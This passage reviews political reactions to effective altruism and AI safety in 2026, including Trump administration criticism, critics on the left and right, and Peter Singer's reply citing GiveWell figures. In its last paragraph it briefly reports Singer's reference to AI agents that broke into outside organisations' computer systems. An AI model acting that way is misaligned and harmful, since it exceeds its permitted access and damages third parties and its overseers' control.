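These arguments reached a much larger audience in September 2026, after several AI company leaders called for slower development. In *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, Scribner (2026) reports that President Trump called the danger a hoax and the US Defense Department posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". Emil Michael, an under secretary there, called the ideology behind AI safety "pretty dystopian". David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, said that groups linked to effective altruism were pushing for regulation that could weaken America against its competitors. In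 *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, Forlini (2026) notes that some critics saw the campaign as a distraction from growing public concern about AI.

Writers on the left rejected the administration's account but did not defend the movement. Futrelle (2026), in *What's the Matter With Effective Altruism?*, dismissed talk of a globalist plot as a conspiracy theory but argued that the movement's excesses went well beyond gloom about AI. Gyauch-Lewis (2026), in *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, argued that Silicon Valley's elite had embraced the movement because it justified hoarding wealth. Scharpf accused the industry of using it to excuse existential risk, which Trump says does not exist. From the right, Atwell (2026), in *The Inhumanity of Effective Altruism*, criticised the movement for harming people.

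Singer answered the administration in October with *The critics of the effective altruism movement don’t understand it* (2026). He wrote that effective altruists, giving through evaluators such as GiveWell, had directed $1.4 billion to charities that should save more than 340,000 lives. He contrasted this with the administration's cuts to foreign aid, and said most people who know what the movement stands for support it. He also said he is not an "AI doomer", but that effective altruists had warned a decade earlier that AI might not do what people want.

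The figure for lives saved is GiveWell's forecast, and Singer credits the movement with money from donors who may never have heard of it. Even so, the figure is good evidence against the claim that effective altruists have only enriched themselves. It does not address the administration's main complaint, about AI policy. Singer answers that complaint by citing recent cases in which AI agents broke into the computer systems of outside organisations. Those cases are good evidence that the danger is not a hoax, though they fall far short of showing that AI could cause human extinction.
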